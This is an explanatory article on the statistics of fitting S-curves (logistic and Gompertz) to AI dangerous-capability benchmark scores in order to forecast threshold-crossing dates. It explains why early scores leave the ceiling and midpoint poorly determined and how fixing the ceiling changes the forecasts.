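# Fitting S-curves to AI capability scores before the midpoint

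## The logistic curve and the dates read from it

An S-curve, or sigmoid, climbs slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off. Researchers use such curves to describe population growth, epidemics and the spread of new products. Forecasters also fit them to AI models' scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone produce a pathogen. They want to estimate when a model will reach a score at which its developer should have stronger safeguards in place.

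Typically, the best model so far solves, say, 15% of the tasks in a test suite (a fixed set of tasks), and someone wants to know when a model will reach the 80% threshold that a developer or regulator has set. The share of tasks a model solves is its pass rate. The forecast is based on the series of record pass rates, which has one point for each new model that beat all earlier ones. This series tends to be short. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted curves to such records for five widely used AI tests, with between seven and ten points for each.

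### What the suites measure and why people want dates

Cyber suites test whether a model can find weaknesses in software, write code that exploits them and, in the harder versions, carry an attack through a whole network. Biology suites mostly test knowledge, especially whether a model can give practical guidance on cultivating and engineering pathogens. Autonomy suites test what a model could do without human help, such as escaping the environment it runs in, acquiring money and computing power, or carrying out a plan with many dependent steps. Safeguards take time to build, so developers and governments want to know the crossing dates, the dates when scores on these suites will reach a chosen threshold.

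Some of this demand comes from formal commitments. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without mitigation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires developers who sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

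Before anyone fits a curve, somebody has to decide which score on which suite counts as reaching the threshold. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three leading developers and found that two described theirs in words and the third had none. OpenAI's lower threshold, for example, covers a model that automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Even a demanding suite gives only indirect evidence. Anterola and colleagues treat results from a simulated corporate network, which takes 32 steps to attack, as a proxy for capability and not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, announcing a public tracker of dangerous capabilities in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, acknowledge that nobody knows exactly where the red lines are.

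### The formula and the crossing date

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the 1830s as a model of population growth. It gives the score y at time t as

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. L is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens out. The midpoint, t0, is the date at which the score reaches half the ceiling and growth stops speeding up; mathematicians also call it the inflection point. The growth rate, k, is the rate of the near-exponential rise at the start. With k at 1.5 a year, a very low score doubles about every five and a half months.

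The same curve follows from a rule about how fast the score grows:

y' = k y (1 - y/L)

Here y', the gain per year, equals the growth rate times the present score times the bracket, which is the fraction of the ceiling still to be gained. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes the bracket as a damping term. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks like an exponential. As y rises the bracket shrinks, and beyond the midpoint it shrinks fast enough to reduce the yearly gain. With a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of 1.5 a year, the suite in the example gains 19 percentage points a year when it stands at 15%, 37.5 points a year at the midpoint and 24 points a year at 80%. The upper half of the curve is the lower half rotated 180 degrees about the midpoint.

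To find the crossing date, write c for the threshold score and set y(t) = c. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

exp(-k(t - t0)) = (L - c) / c

and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

t = t0 + (1/k) ln(c / (L - c)).

With L = 100, k = 1.5 a year and c = 80, the fraction is 80/20 = 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.92 years, so the curve crosses 80% about eleven months after its midpoint. By the same formula, a current score of 15% lies 1.16 years before the midpoint, so on these assumptions the crossing is 2.1 years away.

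The crossing date depends on the midpoint, the growth rate and the ceiling, L. An error of one year in the midpoint moves the crossing date by one year. Halving the growth rate doubles the time between the midpoint and the crossing. The ceiling matters most when it is close to the threshold. Lowering L from 100 to 85 at the same growth rate moves the crossing from 0.92 to 1.85 years after the midpoint. If L is 80 or lower, the curve never crosses the threshold.

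### Why forecasters choose a curve that bends

A straight line or an exponential is simpler than a logistic curve and can fit the data well over a short stretch, but neither can continue for long on a score that must stay between 0 and 100%. In Krakauer's comparison, a straight line was the preferred fit for two of the five tests, both in mathematics.

The example suite's score is 15% today and rising at 19 points a year. An exponential with that score and pace reaches 80% after 1.3 years and passes 100%, which is impossible, about two months later. A straight line with the same score and pace reaches 80% after 3.4 years and passes 100% about a year after that. It also gives negative scores for dates more than about nine months ago. The logistic curve stays between 0% and 100% and reaches 80% after 2.1 years. All three curves have the same score and pace today, so the two-year spread in their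 dates comes entirely from the assumed shape.

The *Benchmarks* page of TakeOverBench, a public tracker, follows this reasoning and projects bounded scores with logistic curves and unbounded measures with exponentials. The main unbounded measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Hours have no maximum, so a time horizon can keep doubling long after growth in a pass rate has had to slow.

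In the classic applications of the logistic equation, a mechanism explains why growth follows the curve. Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, gives the example of smartphone ownership among American adults, where publicity and supply drive the early growth and the limited number of potential buyers ends it. A test suite also has a limited number of unsolved tasks, but solved tasks do not cause others to be solved the way infected people infect others. Fitting a logistic curve to pass rates therefore needs a different justification.

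*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) supplies one. Its model assigns each AI system a single number for capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D. The score is a logistic function of the gap between them, with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(C - D)))

where a depends on how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. A system far below the test's difficulty solves almost nothing, a system far above it solves almost everything, and in between the score rises roughly in line with capability. Suppose now that the capability of the best system grows by a steady amount g each year. The score then traces a logistic curve in time, with a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate of a times g, and a midpoint on the date when capability equals difficulty.

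That result depends on capability growing steadily. If growth speeds up or stalls, the score still stays between 0 and 100%, but it no longer follows a logistic curve over time. The model also reduces everything a system can do to one number, a simplification noted in its description. Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting capability first. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used release dates to predict a language model's Elo rating, a measure of strength from head-to-head comparisons, and then used the rating to predict scores on suites for cybersecurity, software development and AI research.

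A more pragmatic argument is that S-curves work well in practice. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that a sigmoid gave a more robust and stable fit to pass rates than a power law. However, that finding concerns pass rates plotted against computing power, which a lab can control, unlike the date.

### Free ceilings, fixed ceilings and the Gompertz curve

Fitting a curve means finding the parameter values that bring it closest to the observed scores, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the scores. A free-ceiling fit estimates the ceiling, midpoint and growth rate together. A fixed-ceiling fit sets the ceiling in advance, usually at 100%, and estimates only the midpoint and growth rate.

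Krakauer's fits estimated the ceiling from the data. The estimate was 94% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Both are plausible, since a suite may contain broken or mislabelled tasks that no model can get right. For HumanEval, a programming test, the preferred curve had a ceiling of 104%, which is impossible. The fitting procedure did not limit the ceiling to 100%.

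Fixing the ceiling rules out such results and leaves fewer unknowns. It also lets a forecaster transform the scores so that the logistic curve becomes a straight line, which is much easier to fit. However, the scores may not be enough to check whether the assumed ceiling is right. If a tenth of the tasks are unsolvable, a forecaster who fixes the ceiling at 100% will fit the wrong curve, and the error matters most for thresholds near the top.

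The choice of curve matters as well as the choice of ceiling. The best-known alternative to the logistic is the Gompertz curve,

y(t) = L exp(-exp(-k(t - t0))).

The Gompertz curve has the same three parameters as the logistic curve, although k has a slightly different meaning. Benjamin Gompertz proposed the underlying law in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age. Tjørve and Tjørve (2017) recount in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* that by the 1920s forecasters were applying the curve to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars. Its growth stops speeding up at 1/e of the ceiling (about 37%), compared with 50% for the logistic curve. The Gompertz curve is therefore asymmetric, with a short acceleration and a long, slow approach to the top.

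A Gompertz curve reaches a threshold of 80% later than a logistic because it approaches its ceiling more slowly. With a ceiling of 100%, a score of 15% today and a current rise of 19 points a year, the Gompertz takes 3.2 years to reach 80% and the logistic takes 2.1. The data may offer little help in choosing between them. Krakauer compared the two using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower values are better. The logistic and the Gompertz scored 25.9 and 26.1 respectively on MMLU, and 16.7 and 16.8 on GPQA Diamond. These differences are too small to favour either curve.

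### Four views of an early fit

Forecasters disagree about what to do when every score so far lies below the midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues argue that early scores contain much information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the midpoint, so a date read from them deserves little trust. A more hopeful view is that fixing the ceiling, which is known for a pass rate, leaves few enough unknowns for an early fit to give a usable date. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that the bend is already visible, because a sigmoid with its inflection point in the past describes the recent record of AI progress better than an exponential does. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that all growth eventually ends but that this is no reason to dismiss a trend. Forecasters who agree extend the growth without dating the bend.

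## The view that early scores cannot fix the ceiling or the midpoint

An S-curve fitted with a free ceiling to scores from below the midpoint may well give a ceiling and a midpoint, but small errors in the scores can shift both estimates, and therefore the crossing date, by a lot. Sandberg and colleagues, who hold this view, attribute this to the damping term, which is close to 1 at low scores whatever the ceiling is. The size of the effect can be calculated from the logistic formula.

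### Where the ceiling enters the formula

Let A stand for L exp(-k t0). The logistic curve is then exactly

y = A exp(kt) (1 - y/L).

The part before the bracket is a pure exponential with growth rate k, and the bracket is the damping term. Once A has replaced the midpoint as a parameter, the ceiling appears only in the bracket. At a score of 2%, the bracket is 0.98 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.96 if the ceiling is 50%. With A and k unchanged, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 50% reduces a score of 2% by only 0.04 percentage points, a score of 10% by 0.9 points, and a score of 40% by 11 points.

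In terms of reciprocals, the same relation is

1/y = 1/(A exp(kt)) + 1/L

and differentiating with respect to L, while A and k stay fixed, gives

dy/dL = (y/L)^2.

When the score is a tenth of the ceiling, raising the ceiling by one point raises the score by a hundredth of a point. An error in the score therefore causes an error a hundred times as large in the estimated ceiling.

Scores always contain some error. Suppose a suite's 40 tasks are a random sample of the tasks its designers could have written. If a model would solve a share p of all such tasks, its score has a standard error of sqrt(p(1 - p)/40). Dividing this error by (y/L)^2 gives, to first order, the error in a ceiling estimated from a single score. The results below assume a true ceiling of 100%.

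| Score | Sampling error (points) | Change in score per point of ceiling | Implied error on the ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | 0.01 | about 470 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 0.04 | about 160 |
| 30% | 7.2 | 0.09 | about 81 |
| 50% | 7.9 | 0.25 | about 32 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 0.81 | about 6 |

A score of 10% has the same sampling error as a score of 90%, but it leaves the ceiling about 80 times less certain. Adding tasks helps slowly, because the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of their number. A score of 10% on 9,000 tasks is as informative about the ceiling as a score of 50% on 40 tasks. Developers also add noise by releasing models of uneven quality at irregular intervals.

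The midpoint depends on the ceiling through t0 = (1/k) ln(L/A). Because the dependence is logarithmic, doubling the ceiling delays the midpoint by only five and a half months when k is 1.5 a year. Underestimating the ceiling can shift the date at which scores cross a threshold more than overestimating it. If the threshold is 50% and the true ceiling is 100%, removing the ceiling, so that growth stays exponential, brings the crossing forward by five and a half months. Lowering the ceiling to 60% delays the crossing by almost nine months, and with a ceiling of 50% or less the curve never crosses the threshold.

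### Two curves through the same five scores

The calculation so far kept A and k fixed. A free-ceiling fit has to estimate them from the same scores, which adds uncertainty because a change in one parameter can offset a change in another.

Suppose the true curve has a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate of 1.5 a year and a midpoint at t = 0. Evaluators have tested five models at half-year intervals, the last one a year before the midpoint. A second curve has a ceiling of 40%, a growth rate of 1.69 a year and a midpoint at t = -0.90. The table gives the values of both curves at the five test dates and at three later dates.

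| t (years) | L = 100, k = 1.5, t0 = 0 | L = 40, k = 1.69, t0 = -0.90 | Sampling error with 40 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3.0 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.6 |
| -2.5 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.4 |
| -2.0 | 4.7% | 5.4% | 3.4 |
| -1.5 | 9.5% | 10.6% | 4.6 |
| -1.0 (latest score) | 18.2% | 18.3% | 6.1 |
| -0.5 | 32.1% | 26.5% | 7.4 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 32.8% | 7.9 |
| 1.0 | 81.8% | 38.5% | 6.1 |

The two curves are never more than 1.1 points apart over the five scores, which is less than half a task on a suite of 40. But the first curve passes 50% a year after the latest score and 80% eleven months after that, while the second never reaches 50%. Another score half a year after the latest one would not show which curve is correct, because the gap would be 5.6 points, still smaller than the sampling error. After a year the gap is 17 points, a little over two standard errors, but by then the score has already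 reached the midpoint if the first curve is correct.

The second curve can resemble the first because its faster growth offsets its lower ceiling. In *Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability in nonlinear biological models*, Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018) describe this kind of parameter compensation as a cause of unidentifiability, meaning that the data cannot determine a parameter's value.

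### Why the latest scores decide where the curve bends

The evidence for a ceiling in early data is how far scores have fallen below the exponential. That gap is largest in the latest scores, so the estimate of the ceiling depends mostly on the scores of one or two models.

Consider again a suite of 40 tasks with a true ceiling of 100%, and suppose that earlier scores have fixed A and k exactly. When the exponential part of the formula is at 11.1%, the curve is at 10%, or 4 solved tasks. If the newest model happens to solve 3 tasks, the reciprocal formula gives a ceiling of 23%. With 2 solved tasks, the ceiling is 9% and the curve has already passed its midpoint. With 5, the score lies above the exponential, and no finite ceiling fits it. A difference of a few tasks therefore determines whether the fitted curve is already past its midpoint or has no finite ceiling. At the true midpoint, a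 difference of one task matters much less, since solving 19 or 21 tasks instead of 20 moves the estimated ceiling only to 90% or 111%.

When the latest score is too high, the fitting program keeps raising the ceiling until it reaches a limit set by the user or fails to converge. When the latest score is too low, the program returns a finite ceiling not far above that score and predicts that the bend will come soon. Of these two errors, only the second gives a forecaster a date to publish, which is one reason to expect published dates for the bend to be too early.

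Sandberg and colleagues observed this pull towards the present in a simulated outbreak in which individuals infect one another. They repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases as the outbreak progressed. The fitted midpoint stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real bend, at about day 20. Because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, the fitted ceiling tended towards twice the current total. On this pattern, a suite whose best score is 15% would have a fitted ceiling near 30%, so the curve would never reach a threshold of 80%. When the best score reached 25%, the refit would put the ceiling near 50%.

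One simulated outbreak is weak evidence for a general bias, but experience with real data supports it. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) drew on the 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits he estimated he had done over 22 years. He found that every fitting program tends to flatten the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow, and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, he ran several fits with different weights on the data points and kept the one with the highest ceiling, which was usually one that weighted recent points most. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

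Neither source measured how large the bias is for series as short as those for AI test suites. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound on the real one, provided that damping grows at least in proportion to the score, as it does in a logistic curve. If damping is already strong at low scores and then grows little, the estimate is better read as an upper bound. They also treat an estimated midpoint near the present as a lower bound on the real date, but concede that this is of little use, since a forecaster learns only that the midpoint may not have happened yet.

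### Simulated fits with a known answer

Simulation can directly test whether early data fix the ceiling and midpoint, because the researcher knows the true values. The largest such study is Debecker and Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data generated under a wide range of conditions, and tabulated the errors in all three parameters. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error on the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis later recalled 40,000 fits and 95% confidence, but the more cautious figures in the original abstract are safer to use.

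The rule is sometimes encouraging for technology forecasters, who may have decades of sales figures, but it offers little to anyone with early pass rates. Scores below the midpoint fail the coverage condition by definition, and scores from small suites also fail the accuracy condition. To keep the sampling error to a tenth of the score, a suite needs 100 tasks when the score is 50% and 900 when it is 10%. Even when the data meet both conditions, a 20% error on a true ceiling of 100% allows estimates from 80% to 120%, and a curve with an estimated ceiling of 80% never crosses an 80% threshold.

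In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) drew 16 random dates from the left tail of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its midpoint at 0, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. He meant to repeat this a thousand times and report the range of fitted ceilings. The standard fitting routine failed to converge with dates between -5 and -2, and again when he extended the dates up to the midpoint. With dates up to 2, by which time the curve has covered 88% of its rise, the routine worked and the fitted ceilings ran from 0.83 to 1.70. With dates up to 3, they ran from 0.90 to 1.18. Generating more points over the same dates narrowed the range of fitted ceilings where the routine already worked, but did not make it converge where it had failed.

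The true curve is below 0.12 at every date before -2, and Cook's noise was large enough that many of his points consisted mostly of error. Whether a fit converges also depends partly on the software. A reader who commented on Cook's post used a Bayesian fit, which always returned an answer. It starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each parameter, and updates it on the data. With 10,000 observations from the same left tail, the 90% interval for the growth rate was narrow, from 0.91 to 1.01, but the ceiling and the midpoint remained poorly determined. The reader added that the midpoint could be estimated from the left tail alone when both the ceiling and the growth rate were fixed at known values.

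Sandberg and colleagues ran their own Bayesian experiment with the same true curve and noise level. They sampled five points, at t = -5, -4, -3, -2 and -1, and repeated this 500 times. Their priors gave equal weight to every growth rate from 0 to 4, every ceiling from 0 to 2 and every midpoint from -4 to 4. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 (standard deviation 0.14) when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 (standard deviation 0.19) when they supplied the true rate. They conclude that knowing more about the underlying process improves the estimate, but they warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than these averages suggest.

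The averages are weaker evidence than they look, because a prior that spreads the ceiling evenly between 0 and 2 has a mean of 1, which is the true value. A forecaster with no data would therefore have got the average exactly right. The estimate of 1.04 may be close to the truth as much because of the prior as because of the known growth rate. When the growth rate was unknown, five early scores moved the average estimate below the true value, consistent with the low-ceiling bias that Modis describes. Repeating the experiment with a prior centred on a different ceiling would be a fairer test of how much the scores contribute.

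### Fisher information and the two kinds of identifiability

Statisticians have a general measure of how much data can reveal about a parameter. Fisher information is large when a small change in the parameter would noticeably change how probable the observed data are. For a score with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s, the information about the ceiling, with A and k known, is

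(dy/dL)^2 / s^2 = (y/L)^4 / s^2.

Early scores contribute so little because of the fourth power. At equal noise, a score at half the ceiling carries 625 times as much information about the ceiling as a score at a tenth of it. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* explains that the inverse of the Fisher information sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate (the Cramér-Rao inequality). The errors of 470, 32 and 6 points on the ceiling are this limit for a single score, expressed as a standard error.

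When several parameters are unknown, the information becomes a matrix that also reflects how far a change in one parameter can be offset by changes in the others. For the five early scores on the true curve in the two-curve example, each from a suite of 40 tasks, the smallest possible standard error on the ceiling is about 170 points if A and k are known, and about 1,050 points if they must be estimated too. With so few tasks, the standard error on the growth rate is 1.5 a year, as large as the growth rate itself. With 10,000 tasks it falls to about 0.1 a year, which is good enough for most purposes, but the error on the ceiling is still about 66 points. Early scores can be used to estimate the growth rate long before the ceiling, as Sandberg and colleagues hold, but even the growth rate requires a large suite or many models.

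Measurements constrain different parameters before and after the midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues report that Daly and colleagues found early measurements of a growing population sensitive to the growth rate and largely insensitive to the ceiling, and the reverse for late measurements. The information-geometry paper found the same pattern for late measurements in simulated data based on the regrowth of a coral reef. With the ceiling known and observations from only the middle and end of the process, it could not jointly bound the growth rate and starting level. It adds that observations far below the ceiling may provide no information about the ceiling's value.

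Intervening in the process early does not help much either. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) considers an experimenter who can temporarily raise or lower the ceiling of a logistic process to learn its parameters. Early changes were less informative than later ones, because the ceiling has little effect on how the process behaves early on. Someone forecasting pass rates cannot run even that experiment and has to wait for better models.

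These results concern practical identifiability, which is whether the available data are good enough to learn a parameter. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, distinguish this from structural identifiability, which is whether the parameter is learnable in principle. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023) assumes continuous, noise-free observations when testing structural identifiability, and a finite set of noisy, incomplete observations when testing practical identifiability. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable at any stage of growth, but it is not practically identifiable from half a dozen noisy scores below the midpoint.

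A common way to check practical identifiability is the profile likelihood. The analyst fixes one parameter at each of a range of values, refits all the others, and records how well the curve matches the data. A sharp peak in the resulting profile means that the data determine the parameter, while a plateau means that they do not. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) describes this as a generally global notion of identifiability, since it covers values far from the best fit. Fisher information describes only the neighbourhood of one set of values, so an error of 1,050 points is a sign that the ceiling is undetermined rather than a literal range for it.

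For the five scores in the two-curve example, the profile for the ceiling is almost flat over a huge range. With the ceiling fixed at 25%, a curve with a growth rate of 2.1 and a midpoint four months before the latest score stays within 1.3 points of all five. An exponential, which has no ceiling, stays within 0.3 points if it grows at 1.37 a year. Scores from a suite of 40 tasks are not precise enough to distinguish the two curves, even though the first is already levelling off and the exponential reaches 80% thirteen months after the latest score, about ten months sooner than the true curve.

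### Three exact scores and the choice of shape

There is an obvious mathematical reply. A logistic curve has three parameters, so three exact scores determine it completely, however early they are. Sandberg and colleagues accept this. For scores at equal intervals the ceiling even has a simple formula. If r1, r2 and r3 are the reciprocals of the three scores, then

L = (r1 + r3 - 2 r2) / (r1 r3 - r2^2).

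On the true curve in the two-curve example, the scores at t = -3, -2 and -1 are 1.0987%, 4.7426% and 18.2426%, and the formula gives the correct ceiling of 100%. Rounding the scores to one decimal place (1.1%, 4.7% and 18.2%) raises the calculated ceiling to 115%. Rounding them to whole percentages (1%, 5% and 18%) lowers it to 42% and puts the midpoint only two months after the latest score. Scores from a suite of 40 tasks are coarser still, because they come in steps of 2.5 points.

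The reply also assumes that the curve is logistic. Three exact scores also determine a Gompertz curve, and the one through the same unrounded scores has a ceiling of more than 100 million per cent and stops speeding up about 34 years after the latest score. Nobody would believe that forecast for a pass rate, and fixing the ceiling would rule it out. But the logistic curve's correct answer depended on the assumed shape as well as the scores, and in a real case nobody knows in advance which shape is right.

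Sandberg and colleagues make this point in general terms by replacing the bracket in the logistic growth rule with an unspecified damping function, H:

y' = k H(y) y.

The damping function H starts at 1 when the score is zero and falls to zero at the ceiling. In a logistic curve it falls along a straight line, H = 1 - y/L. Other S-curves have other damping functions, and the bend comes wherever H(y) times y is largest. Both the ceiling and the bend therefore depend on H at scores that early data have not reached. A forecaster can try to estimate H at the scores already reached by rearranging the rule to H = y'/(k y), but this divides a noisy estimate of the slope by a noisy score. Even a perfect estimate would describe H only up to the current score.

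The sharpest example from Sandberg and colleagues uses the function H = min(1, 2 - 2y/L), which equals 1 until the score reaches half the ceiling and then falls in a straight line to zero. These curves are purely exponential up to that bend. Two of them with ceilings of 40% and 100% coincide exactly until the score reaches 20%, so even unlimited error-free scores below that level could not distinguish them. In this family, the ceiling therefore fails both the structural and the practical test. They also constructed curves that follow the same path to the same bend and then level off at different heights, so reaching the midpoint does not guarantee a forecast either.

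An abrupt change in H can arise when growth draws on groups that behave differently, even though such a change may look artificial. In one of their simulated epidemics, one group makes up a tenth of the population and another makes up the rest. They ran it with two very different sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation in the groups. The case counts were indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverged strongly. Adoption of a new technology poses the same difficulty if early adopters differ from the majority who follow.

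A test suite could well behave this way if 40 of its 100 tasks need a single well-known technique and the other 60 need a long chain of dependent steps. The early scores would come almost entirely from the 40 easier tasks, and progress on those is little help in predicting when models will begin to solve the rest. The logistic model of test scores avoids the problem only by assuming that task difficulty varies smoothly around one average. Evaluators can at least examine how hard the unsolved tasks are, which gives them information about the upper part of the curve that no fit to the total score provides.

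### Narrow error bars from an assumed shape

Fitting programs usually report an error for every parameter, and sometimes that error is small. It measures only how much the parameters could vary if the chosen curve shape is correct. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". If the early data contain no good information about the ceiling, choosing a family of curves with an identifiable ceiling cannot supply it.

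Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, demonstrated the effect with simulated cell populations. They generated data from a growth law with the damping function 1 - (y/L)^2 and then fitted an ordinary logistic curve, whose damping function is 1 - y/L. The fitted curves matched the data very well by eye, and the growth rate appeared to be well determined. But for populations that started at a tenth and at half of the ceiling, the ranges of likely growth rates both excluded the true value. The two ranges also did not overlap, so an experimenter comparing the populations would have reported a biological difference between identical cells.

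Their simulated cells grew all the way to the ceiling, so a lack of late data did not cause the error. It also affected the growth rate, which is supposed to be the easiest parameter to estimate. A forecaster with only early pass rates has less to work with. When growth reaches the ceiling, the data at least show where it is, and Browning and colleagues note that the differences between a curve and its data can expose a wrong shape. Half a dozen scores from below the midpoint fit almost any shape, so this check is unlikely to help.

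They propose treating the shape of the curve as unknown. They let the damping function vary around the logistic one, within limits set by a prior, and estimated it together with the other parameters. The range of likely growth rates then contained the true value. Applied to early pass rates, the same method would give a realistic error bar but would hardly improve the forecast. Early scores provide no data on the upper part of the damping function, so the estimate there would simply repeat the prior.

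## The view that a known ceiling makes early fits usable

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so a forecaster can fix the ceiling there and estimate only the midpoint and the growth rate. Someone who holds this view can accept every objection to free-ceiling fits and still publish a date, because those objections are mostly about estimating the ceiling.

### A straight line in logits

When the ceiling is known, the logit of a score is ln(y / (L - y)). Putting the logistic formula in place of y gives

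ln(y / (L - y)) = k(t - t0)

which is a straight line in time. Its slope is the growth rate, and it passes through zero at the midpoint. Ordinary linear regression fits it in one step, with no starting guesses and no risk of the convergence failures that Cook met. The technology forecasters Fisher and Pry plotted market shares in much the same way.

With a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 5% to 18% covers the same distance in logits as a rise from 50% to 81%. A forecaster can therefore measure the curve's slope before reaching its steep part. This is the method's main attraction for dangerous-capability suites, where a useful warning has to come while scores are low.

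The logit transformation magnifies noise in low scores. With n tasks and a true pass rate of p, the logit of a score has a standard error of about 1/sqrt(n p(1 - p)). On a suite of 100 tasks, that is 0.46 at a score of 5%, 0.26 at 18% and 0.20 at 50%. A score of zero has no logit. Analysts can deal with both problems by giving low scores less weight, or by fitting the curve to the counts of solved and unsolved tasks.

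Multiple-choice suites, which are common in biology, also have a floor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that random guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options. If f is the floor, the S-curve becomes a straight line when each score y is converted to ln((y - f) / (L - y)). With f = 25% and L = 100%, a score of 30% has a logit of -2.64. Ignoring the floor gives -0.85, which makes the midpoint look much closer than it is.

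### Task difficulty and the shape of the curve

Knowing the ceiling helps only if the curve really is logistic. The capability model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives one when capability grows steadily, and its formula can be derived from the way difficulty varies within a suite. Suppose the best model solves every task whose difficulty is below its own capability, C. If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but with heavier tails, the share of tasks within reach is

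1 / (1 + exp(-(C - D)/s))

where D is the centre of the distribution and s measures its spread. This is the same formula, with 1/s as the slope a. Scores on a suite of very similar tasks therefore shoot up within months, while a suite with a wide range of difficulty takes years to fill.

However, nobody selects tasks to match a logistic distribution, and designers often add a few very hard ones so that the suite will last. Suppose that 80 of a suite's 100 tasks follow the distribution, with a growth rate of 1.5 a year and a midpoint at t = 0, and that the other 20 are harder, with a midpoint four years later. Five half-yearly scores from t = -3 to t = -1 rise from 0.9% to 14.6%. A logit fit with the ceiling at 100% matches all five to within a tenth of a percentage point and predicts that the score will cross 80% at t = 1.1. The true curve slows down near 80%, because mostly hard tasks remain,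 and crosses at t = 2.5, more than sixteen months later than forecast.

For a threshold of 50%, the same fit is wrong by less than two months. A tail of very hard tasks mainly affects predictions for thresholds near the top of the scale, and it doesn't show in early scores because no model has yet solved any of those tasks.

### How one new model moves the date

Suppose the best models have scored 5%, 8%, 12% and 18% on a suite of 100 tasks, at half-year intervals from year 0. The logits are -2.94, -2.44, -1.99 and -1.52, which lie almost exactly on a straight line. The line predicts a score of 26% for a model released at year 2 and reaches 80% (a logit of 1.39) at year 4.6. The table gives the refit for three possible scores for that model.

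| Fifth model's score at year 2 | Growth rate (per year) | Midpoint (year) | 80% crossing (year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.95 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 26% | 0.95 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

A single model can therefore bring the crossing forward by ten months or push it back by eight. The 20% score is only about 1.4 standard errors below the predicted 26%, so sampling error could cause a delay of that size without any real slowdown. A score of 40% is too far above the line to be sampling error, but a strong release could easily produce it. The last point has this much influence because it is at the end of the line and the crossing is far beyond it.

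The estimated crossing also depends on how the forecaster fits the curve. When the fifth model scores 40%, least squares on the raw scores instead of the logits gives a crossing at about year 3.2. The low scores differ by only a few points on the raw scale and have little influence on the fit, so the curve mostly follows the latest two models.

Even if the ceiling and the shape are exactly right, the crossing date estimated from the first four scores has a standard error of about 1.3 years on a suite of 100 tasks, or about five months on 1,000 tasks. This is much more precise than a free-ceiling fit, but the added precision comes from assuming the ceiling, not from the data. A curve with a ceiling of 50%, which never reaches 80%, also passes within a quarter of a point of all four scores.

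### Effective ceilings below 100%

No score can exceed 100%, but the effective ceiling, the highest attainable score, is lower if some tasks are broken, mislabelled or unsolvable. The table uses the reciprocal formula given earlier to show how far the crossing moves when the ceiling falls below 100%, with A held fixed and k fixed at 1.5 a year.

| Effective ceiling | Delay to a 50% crossing | Delay to an 80% crossing |
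|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 1 month | 5 months |
| 85% | 1.6 months | 10 months |
| 83.6% | 1.7 months | 12 months |
| 58% | 10 months | never crosses |

A few broken tasks hardly matter when the threshold is in the middle of the scale, but for a threshold at 80%, the forecaster needs to know the effective ceiling to within a few points. Audits of two well-known suites suggest that designers often do not know it that precisely.

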